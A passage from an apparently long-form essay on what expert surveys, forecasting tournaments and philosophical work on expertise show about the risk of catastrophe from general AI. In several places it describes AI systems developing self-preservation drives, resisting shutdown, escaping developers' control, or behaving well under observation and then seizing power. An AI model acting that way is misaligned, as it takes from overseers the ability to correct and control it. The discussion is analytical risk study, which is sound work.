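A more serious worry is that the people who replied may differ from those who did not. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may be less likely to open a survey about it. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check for this kind of bias, which found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The check can compare groups by traits such as where people work, but not by how worried they were,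 because that is unknown for those who did not reply.

The effect could be large. If 51 per cent of the tenth who replied see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but only 20 per cent of the others do, the true share would be about 23 per cent. That is still a substantial minority, but well short of half of AI researchers. The latest survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. These people know the newest systems best, though they also have the most money at stake.

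### What the answers mean for the default and strong claims

None of these questions tests the default claim directly, because researchers give the probability for the future they expect, in which people work on safety. Someone who fully accepts the default claim is sure that a neglected AGI would become a threat, but would still answer 5 per cent if they thought engineers had a 95 per cent chance of preventing it. Someone who rejects the claim because they think AGI is harmless by itself might give the same answer if they saw a 5 per cent chance that terrorists would use it to end civilisation.

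The answers are better evidence about the strong claim. Anyone who accepted it, and expected people to build AGI and keep it running, should answer nearly 100 per cent when the question sets no time limit. Three-quarters of the researchers answered 25 per cent or less. Few AI researchers therefore seem to accept the strong claim, although some may have been thinking only of the next few decades when they answered.

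### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated the beliefs behind these numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Most of the statements did not specify a time period.

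Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The two groups divide over the main premise of the argument about power, that capable systems will pursue goals.

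Overall, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Of the survey questions described here, this one is closest to the default claim. But a system could have a drive to preserve itself without becoming a serious threat, and the statement does not cover whether people could easily prevent these drives from emerging.

The clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but hear others exaggerate it.

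Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. He writes in his summary that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. At least 37 per cent therefore knew something about the idea, and the share who had heard of it was probably higher.

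The link between knowledge and worry is also weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead people to learn more, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship, which would strengthen the link.

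He also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. A few minutes of reading can't replace months of study, so this was a weak test.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI read, debate and forecast together for eight weeks. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The 11 "sceptics" were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the results do not show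 how common either view is.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of prosperous people would not count.

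The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's final median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Not all of this small movement was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

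The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a failure to listen. They differed in what they treated as normal. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large animals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

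The groups also looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. A good crux concerns an event that one side thinks is much more likely than the other does. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks an event is 80 per cent likely to happen before 2030, and would put the risk at 24 per cent if it did and 4 per cent if it didn't. A sceptic thinks it is only 10 per cent likely and would put the risk near zero either way. If the event doesn't happen, the gap between their risk estimates shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 4.

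The participants found no question nearly that useful. One of their best was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI could survive outside its developers' control and resist attempts to shut it down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

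### Whether they disagree about "if" or "when"

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included harms less severe than extinction, such as AI halving the population or making people so unhappy that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median estimate for all these outcomes together was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group.

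The two groups also differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. This suggests that they disagree mostly about when AI will become that powerful, and less about whether it ever will.

The shift in the sceptics' figures is also consistent with a disagreement about timing. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30 per cent risk over a thousand years would mean a risk of about 2.7 per cent by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. Either they expect the danger to come mostly after 2100, or they think most of it would fall short of an existential catastrophe. Both are probably partly true, but the institute changed the period and the list of harms at the same time, so nobody can tell from these medians how much each contributed.

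The groups disagree mainly about timing, but also about how bad the result would be. The sceptics did not agree that AI will probably cause extinction eventually, and neither group's median forecast for the thousand-year question reached 50 per cent. Many sceptics still considered their own low forecasts worryingly high.

More recent forecasts suggest that superforecasters do not always expect capable AI much later than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel when AGI would arrive, defining it strictly as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median date, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If superforecasters still think catastrophe is much less likely than experts do,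 a later expected date for AGI cannot explain the difference.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied experts' views by using language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026 into premises and conclusions. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, 82 per cent of the pairs were contradictory.

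Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40 per cent of the roots were about cause and effect, such as whether training produces unwanted goals. Another 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were about present-day facts, and only 11 per cent were about values. Optimists mostly argued that engineers can control AI because they design it, whereas pessimists thought dangerous behaviour could emerge without anyone designing it.

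One of their examples compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and thinks each person's own AI assistant will block hostile AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more and a single failure could be final. His view is a version of the strong claim, so that claim has defenders among specialists.

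The method has limits. One host chose all the guests, language models did most of the classification, and people say things on podcasts that they might not defend in print. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The 2023 collaboration used a completely different method and also found that values were not the main source of conflict, which makes the conclusion more credible. The conclusion matters because research can in principle settle a dispute about causes, though perhaps not before the AI systems in question exist.

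### Public statements and individual estimates

Signing a public statement about AI risk doesn't show how likely a person thinks that risk is. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, as it does with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, both signed it, as did the heads of several leading AI companies. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50. Counting signatures also leaves out people who read the statement and declined to sign.

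*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is more specific about how things might go wrong. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that AI systems could soon automate most AI research and development (R&D), which might set off Good's intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months. It warns that people could lose control of the result, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction.

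Their argument depends on a number, r, which measures whether AI researchers' output would grow faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates are based on limited data, and shortages of computing power or the months needed for large training runs could slow progress. Chan and colleagues give no probability of losing control. They say the possibility is serious enough to need urgent attention, a much weaker claim than that it is inevitable.

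Individual researchers have given numerical estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes the estimate correctly but changes the period to "this decade" in its summary, which would leave about four years instead of ten.

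Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey, although their figures look similar. His estimate covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question has no time limit and includes permanent disempowerment. A 10 per cent risk per decade, if it continued, would add up to about 65 per cent over a century.

Hinton said the same month that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible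 loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the risk below 1 per cent, while Yampolskiy put it at 99 per cent in 2024. Both have studied AI for decades. Newspapers are more likely to report striking estimates than ordinary ones, so a collection of quotations is a poor guide to what most researchers think.

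Surveying AI systems doesn't help much. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and found a typical answer of 10 per cent. He warns that the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys.

### Where experts agree and where they do not

Most AI researchers are hopeful about AI but still take the danger seriously. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

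Researchers tend to worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, around 70 per cent about dangerous groups using it to make things like engineered viruses, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

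Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 34 per cent of them would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it was, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it kept its existing speed. A newer survey may show a shift towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The events of that summer may have changed researchers' minds, but a different question or group of respondents could also explain the result.

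Experts disagree most about how likely catastrophe is, how soon AI might be able to cause it, and whether people could keep such a system under control. Specialists who accept the same facts about today's systems still give probabilities of catastrophe ranging from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. There is no expert consensus that general AI must eventually become a catastrophic threat, or that it will remain safe.

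## Whether expert agreement can settle the question

Experts may one day agree about whether general AI must eventually become a threat, and it is worth asking how much that would prove. If nearly every structural engineer says a bridge will hold, drivers are right to cross it. Engineers know how steel behaves, they have learned from bridges that fell, and several of them can check the same design separately. Experts on the distant future of AI have few of these advantages. In outline, the argument against relying on their agreement is:

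1. Agreement among experts is strong evidence when they have relevant knowledge, when results have corrected their past judgements, and when they reached their views independently.
2. A catastrophe caused by general AI would be a first-time event, perhaps in the distant future, and experts on such an event largely fail to meet these conditions.
3. Agreement among them would therefore not settle whether the catastrophe must happen.

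Even if AI researchers unanimously accepted or rejected the strong claim, they could be wrong. But this does not make expert opinion worthless, because evidence can count for something without settling a question.

### How an outsider can judge an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone with no training in a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. He distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a subject and can work out answers to new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what other specialists make of it. A researcher who trains language models may be an expert in the strong sense on how training works, but only in the weaker sense on whether AI will end civilisation.

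Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence, signs of bias, and their past record. He thinks their past record may be the most useful. Most people in 2000 could not have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, outsiders can conclude that they know something.

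Nobody can build a track record of predicting whether AGI ends in catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and afterwards there might be nobody left to check the forecasts. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as which tests a model will pass next year, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting catastrophe.

An outsider can also watch the experts argue and, without understanding the technical points, may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge but not as proof, because a practised debater can look better informed than a shy specialist. Outsiders can follow more of the argument about AI than of a dispute over cancer drugs, for example. They can see without technical training why a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, but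 neither they nor the experts know whether future systems will resemble that robot.

Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. People on both sides of the AI dispute have something to gain. Companies want to sell their systems, and many safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is serious. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some chief executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get one with the same bias.

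### Why independence matters

Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining person, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60 per cent of the time.

Independence helps only if people are right more often than wrong. If each person had a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because the question misleads most people, the majority of a group judging independently would be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Without a record of past answers, nobody could tell whether they were facing a question that most people get right or one that most people get wrong.

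Goldman makes the point about copying with probabilities. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y stand for two experts believing it. Learning that both believe it should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

If a second expert is just as likely to agree with the first whether or not a capable general AI would inevitably become dangerous, the second opinion adds no evidence on the question. This holds even if the second expert agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

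For example, suppose the first expert would believe H 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. An outsider who began with even odds should think H is 80 per cent likely after learning that the expert believes it. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view from separate evidence, the probability rises to 94 per cent. If the second is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, it stays at 80. Agreement from a colleague who listens to the first expert's reasons and looks for mistakes has an effect between these two. If that colleague would agree 90 per cent of the time when H is true and 60 per cent when it is false, the probability rises to about 86 per cent.

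AI experts probably judge arguments for themselves rather than defer to a teacher, but many of them learned the arguments from the same few writers, including Good, Vinge and Bostrom. Fisher and Severini think this affected one well-known forecast. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's reasoning about when superintelligence would arrive and relied on expert surveys instead. But about 68 per cent of the respondents in one of those surveys came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and many may already have absorbed ideas like Vinge's. If so, Bostrom's forecast still relied indirectly on the reasoning he had rejected.

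People can also dismiss an idea without checking it independently, so the number of sceptics doesn't show how many people have examined the argument. Fisher and Severini cite the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of optimistic forecasts like those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini add that academics have often refused to discuss such long-term questions.

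Counting how many experts hold each view is even less reliable when a field is divided. Goldman points out that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. An outsider who knows neither how reliable nor how independent each side's members are has little reason to follow the majority.

### The record of forecasts about AI

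*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when AI would match human abilities. The predictions often differed by fifty years, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from earlier research on expertise. Experts tend to do well on repeated tasks that give them quick feedback and that they can break into parts. A chess player may learn within minutes that a move was bad, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2000 had to wait thirty years to find out whether they were right.

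They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can often predict how long a project will take if it only needs more work and money. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea, which is why mathematicians rarely say when they will solve a famous problem. Likewise, if making AGI safe needs only more testing, experts might estimate the chance of success fairly well, but if it needs an idea nobody has had yet, their estimates deserve much less trust.

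Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction, so Good and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. They agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong redid the comparison.

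| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference may also reflect who enters each field more than what they learn there, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this self-selection as a likely cause of bias towards early dates, and also notes that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers predictions about AI potentially "fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

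Forecasts about other subjects might show how far ahead people can see. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. He also found very few studies that could show what made forecasts accurate, and noted that people who argue about long-range forecasting mostly list a few examples that suit their side. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell which long-range forecasters to trust, although this doesn't show that the forecasts are bad. The strong claim may also concern periods a hundred times longer than those forecasts covered.

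The evidence on shorter-term forecasts is much better. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the institute adds that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

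Most of the participants' mistakes about AI were therefore in the same direction, and averaging more of their forecasts would not have corrected them. The institute found signs of the same problem in 2026, when it wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters do not always make this mistake, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the hacking test Cybench as an exception because the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, which suggests that forecasters did better on the other measures. Its tentative explanation is that some people failed to extend existing trends, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The second group would have misjudged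 how companies behave, and forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on such judgements.

Superforecasters may also have changed their outlook. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting test by 2028, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group about progress in this area. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different account from the institute's summary, so the survey is weak evidence of a change.

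### From speed to danger

People who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated the danger, because faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if AGI arrived before 2040 and 2 per cent if it arrived later. She thought an early arrival was 20 per cent likely, so her overall estimate was 3.6 per cent. If progress since then has persuaded her that an early arrival is 70 per cent likely, her overall estimate should rise to 7.6 per cent.

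That is a large increase, but it depends on her figures of 10 and 2 per cent, which cannot be checked against test scores. She could have underestimated progress and overestimated how much harm a given level of ability would cause. The poor forecasts of 2022 were about progress, so they do not prove that sceptics are wrong about catastrophe.

Mistakes about the speed of AI progress matter even less for the strong claim, which sets no date. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060, the question is still whether any safeguard can hold for as long as the AGI runs.

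### Assumptions about how technology develops

Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute because the two sides mainly disagree about history and the nature of technological change. They address the prior question of whether AI will transform society at all, and leave aside whether it will be harmful. "Transformationalists" think it will, though some consider this inevitable and others only likely. Some sceptics accept long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while others doubt that anyone can usefully make them.

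The disagreement depends on three questions. Can intelligence exist outside a living body, and would people recognise it if it did? How much history should people use to predict technology, and how far ahead can they predict? Will progress accelerate because new ideas keep coming faster than new obstacles, or will it hold steady or slow down? Fisher and Severini think that every forecast about AGI assumes answers to these questions that science cannot prove.

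The third question shows why the data may not settle the matter. Suppose one measure of technology starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit. A second also starts at 1 and grows at nearly the same rate at first, but it follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the first is at 32 and the second at 31, so someone who had only those five years of data could hardly tell them apart. After ten years they are at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and about 970.

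Forecasts based on both kinds of curve have been wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who started from the growth of coal production, predicted that the pace of progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. Modis and Kurzweil have argued for years over which curve fits human progress, and Kurzweil says they differ only over how long the curve will take to flatten.

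Experts sometimes trace their views to something other than technical knowledge. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed". If temperament explains much of the disagreement, a survey of experts partly measures which temperaments the field attracts.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they say the debate does not depend on technical questions with scientific answers. Whether a system has "real" intelligence matters little if it can break into a company's computers. Koçak and colleagues also found that many disagreements about AI are about cause and effect, which researchers can often test. Fisher and Severini are more convincing about the very long run. Whether the yearly risk from AI would keep falling for a thousand years depends on how institutions last and how societies respond to new dangers, and people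 who train language models have no special knowledge of either.

They therefore want more epistemologists, political theorists, and philosophers of history, science and technology to join the debate. These scholars have no better record of predicting AGI than computer scientists, but they might make different mistakes, so agreement between the groups would be stronger evidence. A historian who has studied how slowly factories adopted electric motors might question an assumption that everybody at an AI company shares.

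Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a reason to race to build it, so a consensus among experts could help cause the event it predicted. The strong claim could have a similar effect. If experts agreed that no safeguard could ever work, governments might stop funding research on safeguards, and a preventable catastrophe might happen. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If experts agreed that AGI would be disastrous and governments stopped its development in response, the disaster would not happen, even though the warning might have been correct.

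### Whether disagreement is a warning

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disagreement among experts should worry people. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine will behave. By comparison, they say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe.

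In most fields, immaturity protects people by limiting what experts can build. Physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb, because that requires detailed understanding. AI developers don't need such understanding, because they grow their systems through training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a world in which physicists could grow ever bigger bombs without knowing how they worked. If two-thirds of the leading physicists in that world warned that the bombs might kill distant civilians and the rest called this ridiculous, the disagreement would be a poor reason to continue.

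They are right that disagreement is no evidence of safety. The Manhattan Project is a less fair comparison, because "a substantial risk" is a modest claim. Most AI researchers might accept a similar sentence about AI, since most of the experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Researchers disagree deeply about how likely catastrophe is.

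Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI researchers to alchemists also counts against some of their own confidence. If the comparison is right, it is hard to see how anyone could know that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that predicting failure takes less knowledge than predicting success. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still be confident that a random guess won't open it, as long as only one combination in a million works.

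That reply is sound if very few of the AI systems developers might build would be safe, just as very few combinations open a safe. But if nobody knew how many combinations opened the safe, their ignorance would be no reason to expect a guess to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that safe systems are that rare, which their critics deny. The field's immaturity doesn't support that claim and, if anything, should make both sides less certain.

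The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, cites Armstrong and Sotala's work to argue that the first creation of AI is the kind of event that experts predict badly, partly because they get no feedback. MIRI was discussing when AI will arrive, but the same reason for caution applies to predictions about how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody has had feedback on those either.

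Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to weigh the arguments for themselves, and they think the quality of each side's case "mostly speaks for itself". That is reasonable advice, but it may not end the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, weeks of debate did not change either side's views much.

### What expert opinion is still worth

Someone who accepts all these doubts should still give expert opinion some weight. Suppose a person thinks the default claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and an expert is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that the expert accepts it should raise the person's estimate to about 18 per cent. Agreement among ten such experts would raise it to about 99 per cent if they were fully independent, but only to about 18 per cent if nine had copied the tenth. The real figure would depend on how much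 the experts had checked for themselves, which outsiders can only guess.

Mizrahi is more sceptical. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and that they have much the same biases. His argument is most plausible where experts get no feedback, as with AGI. But it gives outsiders no reason to prefer their own opinions, since they get no feedback either and usually know less about the systems involved.

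Climate science is the best evidence that experts can reach a justified consensus about a future nobody has seen. People have never lived on an Earth three degrees warmer than it was before industry, yet scientists agree on much of what would happen there. They based that agreement on things they could test. They can measure in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, use ice cores to study how the climate changed in the past, and compare projections from the 1970s with the temperatures that followed. So experts can predict an event that has never happened, provided they have tested the mechanisms that would cause it.

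Compared with climate scientists, AI researchers have tested far fewer of the mechanisms that matter. They can measure whether a model resists shutdown today, but they do not have a well-tested theory of how that tendency changes as models improve. An AI might also behave well while it is weak or under observation, then change once it has a real chance to seize power. Climate scientists do not face this difficulty, because carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way however much of it there is and does not behave differently during a test.

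### What researchers could agree on

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that AI researchers copy parts of the process climate scientists use to build consensus. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani suggests that it set up a standing group to work on consensus throughout the year, add a special track for papers on consensus, and hold debates with surveys before and after.

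His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a panel chooses authors from different countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly to discuss the evidence rather than vote on it. If they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty with standard terms tied to probabilities. Their reports can also set out rival interpretations and record dissent. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

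This process would address some of Goldman's worries. Long discussions in which people must give reasons would turn some disciples into critics, and choosing a broad range of authors would make shared bias less likely. Financial bias would be harder to address at NeurIPS, because the conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage it.

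Critics may say that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He suggests starting with which tests of AI systems are reliable enough for regulators to use, and which systems a law should cover. The Biden administration, for example, required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them well, while others consider computing power a poor guide to danger.

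Agreement on these topics would help answer parts of the larger question. Researchers could settle how well a particular model can hack, or whether a training method makes models more likely to deceive. They could also agree in advance on what would count as evidence for the default claim. For instance, they might train a series of increasingly capable models with ordinary commercial care and no special safety work, then measure how often each one tried to escape human control. If attempts became more common as ability rose, sceptics who had accepted the test would have to take the result seriously. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the most capable model in the series to a superintelligence.

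This process is harder to apply to existential risk. Bommasani notes that critics accuse the IPCC of playing down extreme possibilities, because authors agree more easily on expected outcomes they can quantify. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme risks, so a report limited to points of agreement might leave out the most important danger, and readers might take the omission as a sign that there is little to worry about.

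No amount of testing could settle the strong claim, because the claim covers every safeguard that anyone might ever invent. A mathematical proof might do better. Suppose someone published a proof that no system can control its own long-term effects well enough to keep people alive. If mathematicians checked each step and agreed that the proof was valid, their agreement would be very strong evidence, even though the event was distant and had never happened. Engineers and other scientists would then have to judge whether the proof's assumptions were true of real machines. No scientific process can answer whether a comfortable life under machines that make all the important decisions would be a catastrophe, which is also part of the question.

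## How to decide when the distant future is uncertain

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows whether it must eventually become a threat. They can't settle those decisions by pointing to the lack of proof on either side. A wild mushroom that nobody has shown to be poisonous may still kill the person who eats it, and a particular house almost certainly won't burn down tonight, even though nobody can rule it out.

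Finding no danger in a system is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found any danger that was there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system is dangerous, and tests it with a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 9 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 47 per cent. Tests on today's models are more like the weaker method when they are used to judge whether far more capable systems would be dangerous.

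### The burden of proof

A burden of proof determines what to decide when the evidence is inconclusive. A court acquits a defendant when there is too little evidence to convict, without finding him innocent. Medicines regulators do the opposite and require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

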